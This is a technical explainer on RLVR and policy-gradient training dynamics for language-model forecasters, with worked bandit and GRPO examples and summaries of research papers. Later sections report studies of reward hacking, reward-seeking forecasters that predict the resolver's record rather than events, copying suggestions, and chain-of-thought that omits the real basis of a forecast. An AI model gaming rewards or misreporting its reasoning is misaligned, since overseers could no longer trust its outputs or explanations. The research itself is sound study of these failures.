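We can calculate the average recovery time for two arms. Let p be the better arm's probability and Δ the gap in average reward. On average, each update raises the better arm's score by ηΔp(1 − p) and lowers the other's by the same amount, so the difference between the scores grows by 2ηΔp(1 − p). A small change in that difference changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Treating the updates as continuous gives

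dp/dt = 2ηΔp²(1 − p)².

The better arm's small probability slows the recovery in two ways. The learner rarely tries the arm, and when it does raise the arm's score, the probability increases only slightly because it is so small to begin with.

To find the time T that it takes to get from p₀ to 50%, we integrate 1/(p²(1 − p)²), which equals 1/p² + 1/(1 − p)² + 2/(p(1 − p)). The result is

T = [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)] / (2ηΔ).

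With a learning rate of 1 and the gap of 0.01 from the trade-dispute example, the numbers are:

| Starting probability of the better arm | Average updates needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 660 |
| 1% | 5,400 |
| 0.1% | 51,000 |
| 0.01% | 501,000 |

If the starting probability is 1%, for example, the bracket is 100 − 1.01 + 9.19 = 108.18, and dividing by 0.02 gives about 5,409. Once the starting probability is small, making it ten times smaller makes the recovery about ten times longer. In the earlier example, an observer who sees both forecasters on every question would need only about 336 questions to notice the same gap of 0.01. The learner takes much longer because it hardly ever tries the better arm.

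On average, natural policy gradient would be much faster. The difference between its scores grows by an average of ηΔ per update whatever p is, so p takes about 460 updates to rise from 1% to 50% and about 690 to get there from 0.1%. But most of that average growth comes from rare, very large jumps, and some runs never make them.

The recovery times describe only average movement. With noisy rewards, a lucky payout could speed up the recovery, and an unlucky one could push the better arm's probability even lower. A network's learning rate also isn't comparable to the one in this formula, so 5,400 updates can't be converted into a number of training steps for a language model.

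### Small gaps need small steps

A smaller learning rate η reduces the risk that the policy stops exploring too early. Baudry, Johnson and colleagues found in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?* that with two arms and rewards between −1 and 1, the threshold for η is close to Δ, the gap between the arms' average rewards. Below this threshold, the total reward lost by not always picking the better arm grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Above it, on some bandits, the loss grows at least roughly as fast as the number of steps raised to the power 1 − Δ/η.

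The test used a bandit in which each arm paid either +1 or −1, with an average of 0.1 for one arm and 0 for the other. The table shows the share of 10,000 runs that had done worse than picking arms at random.

| Learning rate | After 5,000 steps | After 10,000 steps | After 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 7.6% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 19.9% | 17.6% | 15.5% |

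The number of failed runs falls over time at every learning rate, which fits the convergence theorem. But at the highest rate, quadrupling the number of steps corrects fewer than a quarter of the failed runs.

For a gap of 0.01, the threshold learning rate would be 0.01. At that rate, the policy would be much less likely to abandon the better arm by accident, but raising the probability of choosing that arm from 50% to 99% would take about 541,000 updates on average. A developer who doesn't know the gap in advance can't tell which learning rate is safe.

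With more arms, the learning rate may need to be much smaller. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) considers two good arms with nearly equal rewards among many bad ones. Both good arms gain probability as the bad ones lose it, but the one that happens to be slightly ahead gains faster, because its score rises in proportion to its own probability. Unless the learning rate is about as small as Δ², where Δ is the gap between the good arms' rewards, the algorithm "picks a winner" at random before it has gathered enough evidence to tell them apart. For a gap of 0.01, Δ² is 0.0001. The proof uses a continuous-time approximation, but simulations of the ordinary algorithm behave the same way.

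This case may be the most relevant to forecasting. Training can quickly discard nonsense and malformed answers, and in doing so settle on one of two plausible methods before the small difference in their scores becomes detectable.

### Lost variety in language models

Researchers have seen language models quickly narrow their output during RLVR on maths problems. They often track this with entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about its next token and is zero when one token is certain. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. The model's average entropy started at about 0.25, roughly the uncertainty of a 93–7 split between two tokens. It dropped sharply within 50 training steps and then approached zero.

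They explain this collapse by looking at individual tokens. Rewarding a token that already has a high probability makes the model's output more predictable, which lowers entropy, while rewarding an unlikely token raises entropy. Early in training, the first effect consistently outweighs the second.

Several remedies adjust this balance. An entropy bonus rewards uncertainty directly, even where the model has good reason to be certain, and a large bonus can overwhelm the real reward. Chung and colleagues point out that the bonus also prevents the policy from settling fully on the best arm. GRPO limits how much an update can raise a token's probability, and clip-higher relaxes that limit from 20% to 28%. Xu, Zhao and colleagues find that this limit mostly affects tokens whose reinforcement would increase entropy. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov restrain the small share of token updates that reduce entropy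 most.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues propose their own method, OPEFO, which reweights entropy-reducing and entropy-raising updates so that their effects on entropy cancel. If the entropy-reducing updates in a batch are three times as strong in total as the entropy-raising ones, OPEFO multiplies the first group by 0.5 and the second by 1.5. They report that it gave the best results on six maths benchmarks with two base models, and the steadiest entropy.

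A more direct remedy from the bandit literature is to make the learner keep trying every arm. Chung and colleagues prove that even natural policy gradient reaches the best arm if the learner does this often enough and weights the rewards to correct for the forced picks. The minimum probability of each arm may shrink over time, but it must shrink more slowly than 1/√t. This remedy is hard to apply to a language model because, unlike a bandit's arms, the ways it could reason about a tariff can't all be listed.

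### Rare correct methods

In practice, the model tries only the methods that appear in its rollouts. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group of rollouts changes the policy without including a rare correct method. On a maths problem, let μ be the chance that a rollout is correct and τ the chance that it is correct and uses the rare method. GRPO learns nothing when all N rollouts are right or all are wrong, so the chance of an update that misses the method is

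(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

If half of the rollouts are correct and 2% use the rare method, the chance that a group produces an update without including the rare method is 48% with two rollouts, 84% with eight, 52% with 32 and 8% with 128. Very small groups do less damage because they often produce no update, and very large ones because they usually include the rare method. Groups of eight, a common size, usually produce an update and usually miss the rare method.

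When no rollout in a group uses a correct but rare method, the update can raise the probability of other correct answers at that method's expense. The model's overall accuracy can then rise while the method disappears. With eight rollouts, about 85% of groups would miss a method that the model uses 2% of the time. If a group's rollouts all earn the same reward, there is no update, which protects the methods the group missed. Small groups lose this protection in forecasting because their rollouts usually give different probabilities and earn different rewards.

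Plyusov and colleagues' remedy is to shrink the updates on problems that the model already solves often. Trained this way with eight rollouts per problem, Qwen2.5-7B solved 70.3% of maths problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 64.1% under ordinary GRPO, and its accuracy on a single attempt did not suffer. The remedy relies on knowing which answers are correct, so it has no exact equivalent in forecasting, where a good forecast can earn a poor score by chance.

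### Total entropy is a poor guide

Low entropy does not by itself show that a model has abandoned a good strategy. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on 8,000 maths problems with six RLVR methods. The methods' entropy did not predict their accuracy. One of them, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its models solved 61% and 71% of the problems in MATH500, a standard benchmark.

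Total entropy can fall because the model makes fewer mistakes, words the same solution more uniformly, or loses distinct ways of solving a problem. Only the last of these resembles the bandit's failure. Yu and colleagues found more uncertainty in failed answers than in successful ones for every trained model they compared, so some of the fall in entropy may come from making fewer mistakes. But when they grouped correct solutions by strategy, the variety of strategies had shrunk in every trained model for which they could measure it. They trained each model only once, and they treat the link between this variety and success over many attempts as exploratory.

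In one of their runs, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% on MATH500 within 400 steps, as its answers grew until they hit the length limit. The model then got stuck because nearly every rollout failed, so most groups had equal rewards and gave it almost nothing to learn from.

All these experiments use maths problems, whose rewards don't depend on luck in future events. To look for abandoned methods in a forecaster, a developer could sample many chains of thought from the untrained model on questions that neither model has trained on, group them by method, and score each group's forecasts. If a method that the trained model has almost stopped using scores better than the ones it kept, training narrowed too early. Finding a gap of 0.01 in score would take at least a few hundred independent questions, but the developer could give the rare method as many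 trials as the common one.

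## A two-step problem: when unlimited data still rewards the wrong steps

The bandit learner goes wrong because of unlucky samples. That couldn't happen if every batch were infinitely large and the model kept trying every way of reasoning. Training would then favour whatever gets more reward on average, so it would favour correct reasoning only if correct reasoning gets more than incorrect reasoning. One theorem about RLVR assumes that it does and proves that correct reasoning becomes more common. Another shows that a correct step can get less reward on average than a wrong one if the model usually gets the other steps wrong.

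### If correct reasoning succeeds more often

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's rollouts for a maths problem into those with correct reasoning, meaning accurate and complete, and those without. Let c be the share of rollouts with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning reaches the right answer, and β the chance that incorrect reasoning does. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The paper's theorem assumes that α is greater than β.

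The proof is short. The average reward is μ = cα + (1 − c)β. Correct reasoning beats this average by α − μ = (1 − c)(α − β), and incorrect reasoning falls short of it by c(α − β). GRPO divides by the standard deviation σ of the rewards, so the average advantages are

(1 − c)(α − β)/σ for correct reasoning and −c(α − β)/σ for incorrect reasoning.

The first is positive and the second negative, so the average update makes correct reasoning more common.

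Wen and colleagues also assume a large group of rollouts, so that the group's mean and spread settle at μ and σ. The direction of the update doesn't depend on this assumption, though the formulas do. In a group of any size above one, rewarded rollouts have a positive advantage on average, unrewarded ones have a negative advantage, and the advantages average to zero over all rollouts. A class of rollouts that earns the reward more often than average therefore has a positive average advantage. This holds even with the division by the spread, because every reward is either 0 or 1. It does not apply to forecasts scored by the Brier or log rule, where the division causes overconfidence.

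The proof does not depend on the reasoning being correct. The same algebra works for any property correlated with success, and Wen and colleagues use it to explain why answers get longer during training, because long chains of thought succeed more often than short ones. The result therefore depends on the assumption that α exceeds β. They justify this by the strong sense of logic that models acquire from their original training, but they concede that the assumption can fail, and that training may then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

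### Seventy per cent against sixty

In mathematics α can be close to 1 and β close to 0. In forecasting, luck pulls them together. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose sound reasoning earns the reward 70% of the time, unsound reasoning 60%, and each accounts for half of the rollouts. Then μ is 0.65, σ is 0.477, and Wen's formula gives sound reasoning an average advantage of

0.5 × 0.1 / 0.477 = 0.105.

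If sound reasoning always succeeded and unsound reasoning never did, the advantage would be 1. The direction is still right, but each rewarded rollout has an advantage of 0.73 and each unrewarded one has an advantage of −1.36, whether its reasoning was sound or unsound.

The formula treats each rollout's success as a separate event, but forecasts of the same question share an outcome. The same percentages can arise if every question has a likelier side with a 70% chance and a forecast earns a point when the side it favours comes true. Sound reasoning always leads to the likelier side, so its success rate is 0.7. Unsound reasoning leads to the likelier side on three quarters of the questions and to the other side on the rest, so its success rate is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6.

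On three quarters of the questions, all the rollouts then agree, so their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. On the remaining quarter, sound rollouts have an advantage of +1 with probability 70% and −1 with probability 30%. Their average advantage over all questions is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, which takes about 96 independent questions to reach two standard errors. When the less likely outcome occurs on a question where the rollouts disagree, α is 0 and β is 1. This reverses the theorem's assumption, so a larger group only reinforces the unsound reasoning more reliably. For uncertain events, α can exceed β only on average over many questions.

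A developer can strengthen the signal by choosing questions on which unsound reasoning fails more often. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, model β for a question with n options as

β = (1 − λ)s + λ/n,

where λ is the weight of pure guessing and s is the model's tendency to prefer the right option despite flawed reasoning. Implausible wrong options raise s, because the model can eliminate them without solving the problem. Guo and colleagues cut exam questions down to two options, trained two small models on them, and tested the models on questions with ten. When the wrong option was the weakest available, the models scored 49.4% and 39.9%. When it was the strongest, as judged by the model itself, they scored 53.2% and 47.0%. A randomly chosen wrong option did nearly as well as the strongest, at 52.4% and 46.7%, so most of the benefit came from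 avoiding feeble ones.

The equivalent in forecasting would be to train on questions where a quick forecast and a careful one disagree. If the developer in the example kept only the quarter of questions where the two disagree, the average advantage would rise from 0.10 to 0.40, and she would need about 21 questions instead of 96. She would have to choose them before knowing the outcomes, because selecting by outcome would change how often events happen in the training data.

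### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Wen and colleagues also looked for evidence that correct reasoning becomes more common. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if its chain of thought is also correct. If 8 of 100 sampled answers are right but only 2 of those have correct reasoning, Pass@10 is 58% and CoT-Pass@10 is 19%.

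They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that other researchers had trained using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On problems from AIME, an American math competition, the original model caught up on Pass@K as the number of attempts grew, and sometimes overtook the trained one. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems are the better evidence because they appeared after the model's training data ended. The effect was weaker on two easier benchmarks, Math-500 and AMC23, and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

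Wen and colleagues used a small language model, with 8 billion parameters, to grade whether each chain of thought was correct. They graded each one several times, combined the verdicts by three different rules, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. Repeated grading reduces random errors but not a consistent bias. The grader may have been biased towards the trained model's style, because it came from a family of models trained to write long, explicit solutions.

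The researchers then repeated the training themselves and tracked the share of right answers that had correct reasoning. That share rose from the first steps, as the theorem predicts. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those answers still contained flawed reasoning. The formula explains why the flaws could persist. When flawed reasoning also reaches the right answer almost every time, α and β are both close to 1, so training has hardly any difference to act on.

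### Two errors that cancel

The theorem compares whole chains of thought, but training adjusts individual steps, and a correct step helps only if later steps use it. For example, two sign errors in a calculation can cancel, so a student who always makes the second error will get more right answers by also making the first.

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) gives an example of this that can be solved by hand. The model receives a symbol, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and writes two more. The verifier accepts three strings: 1-1-1, 2-1-1 and 1-2-2. So writing 1 twice is always right, and writing 2 twice is right only when the given symbol is 1. The model can adjust how often it writes each symbol at each step, but it can't make the choice depend on the given symbol.

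Let p be the probability of writing 1, the same at both steps to begin with. If the model's first step is 1, it succeeds when its next step is also 1, which has probability p. If its first step is 2, it succeeds only when the given symbol was 1 and its next step is 2, which has probability (1 − p)/2. The correct first step helps only if

p > (1 − p)/2, or p > 1/3.

The same calculation applies to the second step.

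Barzilai and colleagues call the ratio of these two success rates the task-advantage ratio. In general, it is the chance of success when the model takes a given step, divided by the chance of success when it takes a different step at that point. Here it is 2p/(1 − p).

| Probability of a correct step | Success after a correct first step | Success after a wrong first step | Task-advantage ratio | Overall success |
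|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 45% | 0.22 | 41.5% |
| 30% | 30% | 35% | 0.86 | 33.5% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1 | 33.3% |
| 40% | 40% | 30% | 1.33 | 34% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% | 3 | 44% |
| 90% | 90% | 5% | 18 | 81.5% |

Training in this example uses a plain policy gradient on successful rollouts only. Barzilai and colleagues prove that the average change in a step's score is proportional to

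P(step | success) × (1 − P(step)) × (1 − 1/ρ),

where ρ is the task-advantage ratio. The expression equals the step's share of successful rollouts minus its share of all rollouts. At p = 20%, for instance, only 11% of the successful rollouts begin with the correct step, so the update makes that step rarer. This lowers p, which makes the correct step still less useful.

A model that starts below one third therefore ends up always writing 2 and succeeds half the time, while one that starts above it ends up always writing 1 and always succeeds. With infinite batches, this happens at any step size, so the result isn't due to luck that more data could remove. Simulations with batches of 256 gave the same result.

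Every update still raises the success rate, which is p² + (1 − p)²/2. This rate is lowest at p = 1/3 and rises to 50% at p = 0 and 100% at p = 1. The starting success rate does not show which way a model will go. A model with p = 10% succeeds 41.5% of the time and moves toward 50%, while one with p = 40% succeeds 34% of the time and moves toward 100%.

GRPO has the same problem. Without division by the spread, its average update follows the slope of the same curve, so the threshold is still one third. Dividing by the spread, with large groups, lowers the threshold to one quarter, because it gives extra weight to prompts the model seldom solves, and here only the correct method solves the harder prompt.

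The way the developer collects successes matters more. The proof pools all successful rollouts, so most come from the easier prompt. If the developer instead retried every prompt until the model solved it, half of the successes would come from the prompt that only 1-1 can solve, and the model would learn the correct steps from any starting point. The paper describes such retries in its set-up, but its proofs don't use them. At p = 10%, the harder prompt would need about 100 attempts per success.

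A more flexible model that could choose its steps separately for each prompt would learn 1-1 for the prompt 2, and would settle on 2-2 for the prompt 1 whenever it started below one half. In that case, it would have a perfect score while using the intended method on only half of the problems.

### When every correct step helps

Barzilai and colleagues also prove a positive result. Suppose that at every point in the chain the correct step has a task-advantage ratio of at least 1 + m, for some fixed margin m above zero, and every wrong step has a ratio below 1. This must hold for the initial model and for any model that takes each correct step at least as often. With suitable batches and step sizes, training then reaches a success rate of 1 − ε with high probability, in a number of updates proportional to

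(1 + 1/m) S² log(S/a) / a²,

where S is the number of steps in the chain and a is the smaller of ε and the initial probability of the least likely correct step.

Doubling the length of the chain thus makes training take a little more than four times as long, which is mild growth for a reward that doesn't identify which step was right. Rare skills lengthen training more. If the least likely correct step starts with a probability of 1% instead of 10%, and ε is no smaller than that, the bound grows more than a hundredfold.

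The condition holds when each mistake lowers the chance of success independently of the others. If a wrong step multiplies that chance by λ, the correct step's ratio is 1/λ and the margin is (1 − λ)/λ, however long the chain is. A mistake that halves the chance of success gives a margin of 1. Barzilai and colleagues think most reasoning problems are like this, because language models often recover from a wrong step.

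Parity problems are at the other extreme. The model receives d numbers, each 1 or −1, and must give the product of a hidden subset of them. It goes through the numbers one at a time, multiplying each one in or skipping it. One or more wrong choices make the final answer a coin toss. If the model starts by choosing at random, a correct choice at one step matters only when all the other choices are correct too, so the margin is 1/2^(d−1). With ten numbers, a correct step raises the success rate from 50% to about 50.1%, and detecting the difference at two standard errors would take about two million rollouts with the correct step and two million with the wrong one. With twenty numbers, it would take about two trillion of each. The average update still points the right way, but no developer could collect enough data to benefit from it.

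### The same trap with a proper score

The positive theorem requires that the correct chain always pass the verifier, and forecasts don't meet that condition. The rule for the direction of the update still applies, because it depends only on the chances of success. Suppose luck reverses the verifier's verdict 30% of the time in the example with three symbols. A success rate of s then becomes 0.3 + 0.4s. The threshold stays at one third, since the two success rates are still equal there, but the difference between them shrinks to 40% of its size. At p = 60%, the correct first step now succeeds 54% of the time and the wrong one 38%, instead of 60% and 20%. Luck therefore slows learning of the correct first step, but it isn't why training favors the wrong one below the threshold, and averaging luck out doesn't prevent that.

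Even a strictly proper score can reward the wrong steps, as another invented example shows. Half the questions have a true probability of 70% and the other half 90%. The model first reads the evidence, either estimating the probability accurately or doubling its distance from 50%, capped at 100%. Then it either reports the result or, out of caution, moves it halfway back towards 50%. The last column shows the average squared distance from the true probability, which is the part of the Brier score that the model can control.

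| Reading of the evidence | Caution | Report when the truth is 70% | Report when the truth is 90% | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated | Yes | 70% | 75% | 0.011 |
| Accurate | Yes | 60% | 70% | 0.025 |
| Exaggerated | No | 90% | 100% | 0.025 |
| Accurate | No | 70% | 90% | 0 |

Correcting either error alone more than doubles the penalty. If the model chooses separately at the two steps and starts with the same probability of getting each right, plain policy gradient leads to the best forecasts only if that probability is above about 35%. Below that, the model learns to exaggerate and then hedge.

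This trap exists because the errors are all-or-nothing. A model that could exaggerate slightly less and hedge slightly less would gradually improve its score until its forecasts were perfect, but its reasoning could still be wrong. If it stretches the distance from 50% by a quarter and then shrinks it by a fifth, 70% becomes 75% and then 70% again, and 90% becomes 100% and then 90% again. Once the two errors cancel, the model can't earn a higher reward by correcting them.

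### Habits that travel with success

Since Wen's proof works for any property that goes with success, training can also spread habits that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that is visible in the output, the change in its average level after an update equals

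Cov(w, s),

where s measures the trait in a rollout and w is the rollout's new probability divided by its old one. If half of the rollouts show a trait and the update makes each of them 10% more likely and each of the others 10% less likely, the covariance is 0.05 and the trait rises from 50% to 55%. The equation is true by definition, so it can't say which traits will spread. That depends on what happens to accompany high rewards.

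In their main experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic questions with four options. Each prompt included a suggestion from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. They varied how often the suggestion was correct, from 10% to 90%, and trained three copies of the model on 1,600 questions at each rate. Models trained with suggestions that were correct at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

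Doing the sum correctly would have earned the reward every time. The model probably learned to copy the suggestion instead because it was so small that it often got sums wrong, and copying, which was right 50% of the time, earned more reward at first. If so, what training reinforced depended on the starting model, as in Barzilai's example. A forecaster that reads news could similarly learn to repeat whatever expert an article quotes, if the experts are right more often than its own early analysis.

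Measurements before training can partly predict such changes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an equation, borrowed from population genetics, that combines how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning with how much better it scores than the alternatives. With one constant fitted to a single run, the equation's predicted gains in reward correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. A forecasting developer could apply the same idea to methods of reasoning, but would need to remeasure each method's advantage during training because the advantage can change. In the example with three symbols, the correct step's advantage depends on how often the model already takes the other step.

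### What varied training favours

More varied questions seem like an obvious remedy, because a shortcut that works for trade disputes may fail for elections. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

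One possible reason is that luck averages out better for habits that apply to many subjects. If a developer spreads 10,000 questions evenly over 100 subjects, a habit that applies to one subject is shaped by only 100 outcomes, while a habit that applies everywhere is shaped by all 10,000 and can become established with a much smaller advantage.

Sound methods, such as starting from a base rate and asking what the evidence adds, are general in this sense. Repeating the quoted expert is also general, and so is reward-seeking, an example from Apollo Research's framework in which the model works out what will score well and does that. With a strictly proper score and an accurate record of outcomes, a reward-seeking forecaster would report the same probabilities as an honest one. The two would differ where the record is faulty, because the reward-seeker would forecast what the resolver will record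 rather than what will happen.

Training on varied subjects therefore favours shortcuts that work in all of them over those that fail in some. To discourage a forecaster from copying experts, a developer would have to include enough questions where the quoted experts are wrong and the other evidence in the articles shows it.

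## Written reasoning: do better scores come from better reasons?

Suppose two rollouts forecast whether a central bank will raise interest rates next month. In one, the forecast is based on inflation and recent speeches by officials. In the other, it is based on next month having five Fridays and a claim that rates rarely rise in such months. Both forecasts are 30%. Under the Brier score, both earn −0.49 if rates rise and −0.09 if they don't, so the reward favors neither argument.

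### Equal forecasts, equal rewards

If the two arguments lead to the same probability on every question, they always receive the same reward, whatever the outcome and whichever scoring rule the developer uses. More outcomes would then not help show which argument is sound. The sound argument can receive a higher reward only where the forecasts differ, and under the Brier score an error of δ reduces the reward by only δ² on average.

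Even when the two arguments earn equal rewards, training doesn't keep them in their original proportions. In the bandit model with plain policy gradient, if two methods are equally good, the one that starts out more common gains faster. Suppose the model initially uses the inflation argument 10% of the time, the Friday argument 30%, and a worse method 60%. By the time the worse method has fallen to 5%, the average updates have raised the Friday argument to 87% and lowered the inflation argument to 8%.

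*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of language models as forecasters, notes that in practice two models can give similar probabilities and earn similar scores while reasoning very differently.

### When unsound reasoning lowers the score

The best reply is that unsound reasoning can't keep giving the right probabilities if the questions are varied enough. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of simplifying 16/64 by crossing out both sixes, which leaves the correct answer, 1/4. The same trick turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2, so a varied set of fractions would expose it. Likewise, a forecaster using the Friday argument would eventually be asked about a month with five Fridays and soaring inflation.

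How soon this affects training depends on how often the two arguments disagree. If the Friday argument is off by 0.2 on 1% of questions and correct on the rest, it loses only 0.0004 per question on average. With true probabilities of 70%, distinguishing that loss from luck would take about 8,400 independent questions.

The reply also depends on the unsound argument doing worse where the two arguments disagree. This condition fails when one error cancels another, as with the forecaster that exaggerates and then hedges. The model must also sample the sound argument often enough for training to reinforce it. Finally, the forecast must come from the written reasoning. If a model works out 30% internally and then writes an argument about Fridays, the bad argument never produces a bad forecast, however varied the questions are.

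Evidence from human forecasters gives the reply some support. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 55,463 forecasts with written reasons from a geopolitical tournament held between 2011 and 2015. A language model scored each explanation for 60 patterns, such as using base rates or oversimplifying, and the researchers combined these into one quality score. The quality score's correlation with accuracy was 0.19 for single forecasts but 0.51 for forecasters' results over a season. We would expect this if good reasoning helps and luck hides the benefit on any one question.

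Even the higher correlation leaves about three quarters of the differences between forecasters unexplained, and the score identified weak forecasters better than it identified the best ones. People who know more about a subject may forecast better and explain themselves better, even if the explanation adds nothing to the forecast. Also, no one had trained these forecasters by adjusting everything they wrote according to how the event turned out.

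### Does the text determine the answer?

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought by cutting the chain short. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) do this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They stop the chain after each token, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability it gives to the answer it reached with the full chain. Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is the average distance between these early probabilities and the final one. If the model gives its answer a 90% chance before it starts writing, and that probability never changes, CIR is zero. If the probability climbs from 10% to 90% only near the end, CIR is high.

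Their second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), concerns whether an outside reader can follow the text. They delete the answer from the chain and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to infer it, once with the original question and once without. SR is the share of cases in which GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times. Neither measure checks whether the reasoning is correct, since a wrong argument can be both clear and decisive.

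Yu and colleagues used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 tasks that included geometry, logic puzzles and rearranging the numbers in a grid. Accuracy improved overall, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the written reasoning had little effect on the answer in those tasks. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

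To test whether the model needed its reasoning, Yu and colleagues trained another copy to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this copy did about as well as the one that reasoned, or slightly better. On tasks where at least one measure stayed high, reasoning raised accuracy by about 18 percentage points. So the reward should be expected to shape the written reasoning only on tasks where that reasoning helps.

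The starting point matters too. The researchers took eight tasks on which both measures had been close to zero and first trained the model to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model, o3-mini. The imitated text did not include the marked final answer. They then applied the same RLVR as before. These are the approximate results at the end:

| Examples imitated before RLVR | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
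| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Final accuracy was about 30% without examples and between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Both measures kept rising during RLVR once the model had been given examples, so outcome rewards can strengthen useful reasoning that a model already has. But the examples came from a stronger model, and training on outcomes alone had not taught the small model the same methods. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), which studied a task closer to forecasting, also trained its model on example reasoning first, because reinforcement learning alone had led to reward hacking and incomplete reasoning.

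### A forecaster that mostly decides before it reasons

A language model can often rotate a small grid without writing anything down, so those puzzles may understate how much a forecaster relies on its reasoning. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested two real forecasters, the Eternis-Forecaster models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The smaller one is Qwen3-8B, further trained for forecasting with a method like RLVR. The questions are open-ended, like those Chandak and colleagues introduced, and the prompt includes news articles.

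The researchers made the larger model answer without a chain of thought. On 67% of questions, this immediate answer matched the one it most often gave after reasoning. Its confidence hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two conditions. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points, and it corrected wrong immediate answers just 4% of the time.

This weakens the reply about varied questions. If the chain of thought adds so little accuracy, a sound chain usually can't earn much more reward than an unsound one. But these models receive their articles in the prompt, while AlphaBet writes search queries to find its own, and training did improve its research. So outcome rewards influence a written research plan more than an explanation of evidence the model already has.

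Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the stated reasons were the real ones. They removed one article at a time from the smaller model's prompts, 1,303 times in all. In 460 cases, the stated probability moved by more than five points. In 107 of these, or 23%, the reasoning changed no more than it usually did between two attempts at the same question, so the article had apparently influenced the forecast without affecting the explanation.

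That share is probably too high. Each probability was an average of only three forecasts. If single forecasts of the same question typically vary by 10 points, chance alone would typically move the difference between two such averages by about 8, so some of the 460 changes may have had nothing to do with the missing article. The measure of change in the reasoning was also crude, because it compared words and sequences of characters, not arguments.

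The result was different when the researchers added false evidence, putting one misleading article into the prompt for each of 489 questions. The model accepted the article and openly cited it on 81% of the questions. In only 2.5% of cases, the article swayed the forecast without appearing in the reasoning. The model usually reported accurately why its forecast changed, but it often relied on false evidence, so accurately reported reasons can still be bad ones.

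### What the model's internal states reveal

Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to predict whether the 8-billion-parameter forecaster's answer would turn out to be correct. The probe's expected calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. Answers with a stated confidence of 93% were correct 70% of the time.

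This does not show that the model knew more than it wrote. The probe and the stated confidence were equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, each with a discrimination of 76%. The probe was only better calibrated, and it had learned from past outcomes, while the stated confidence had not been corrected against them. A simple table of corrections might have calibrated the stated confidence equally well. In a separate test on maths problems, a model trained to be calibrated had a calibration error of 0.125 after such a correction, slightly better than the probe's 0.143.

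The better evidence of unstated information comes from GLM-4.5-Air, the model that Ye and colleagues later turned into AlphaBet. The probe's discrimination was 78%, compared with 69% for the model's stated confidence. The probe was still clearly better after the researchers removed rollouts that stated a probability midway through the reasoning. A correction table can't produce this improvement, so the model's activations contained information about its likely errors that was missing from its stated confidence.

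### Right answers from wrong steps

Researchers can use maths problems to study bad reasoning without the luck of real events. Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths answers alone and examined its correct solutions by hand. Some relied on unproved assumptions that happened to be true, and some contained errors that cancelled out. Others contained what they call "miracle steps", where the model abruptly wrote the correct result after a confused derivation.

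The likely explanation is that the model could recall or guess the result without deriving it. The researchers made it answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of problems with other kinds of flawed solution. Mang and colleagues suspect memorisation but note that this evidence is only a correlation.

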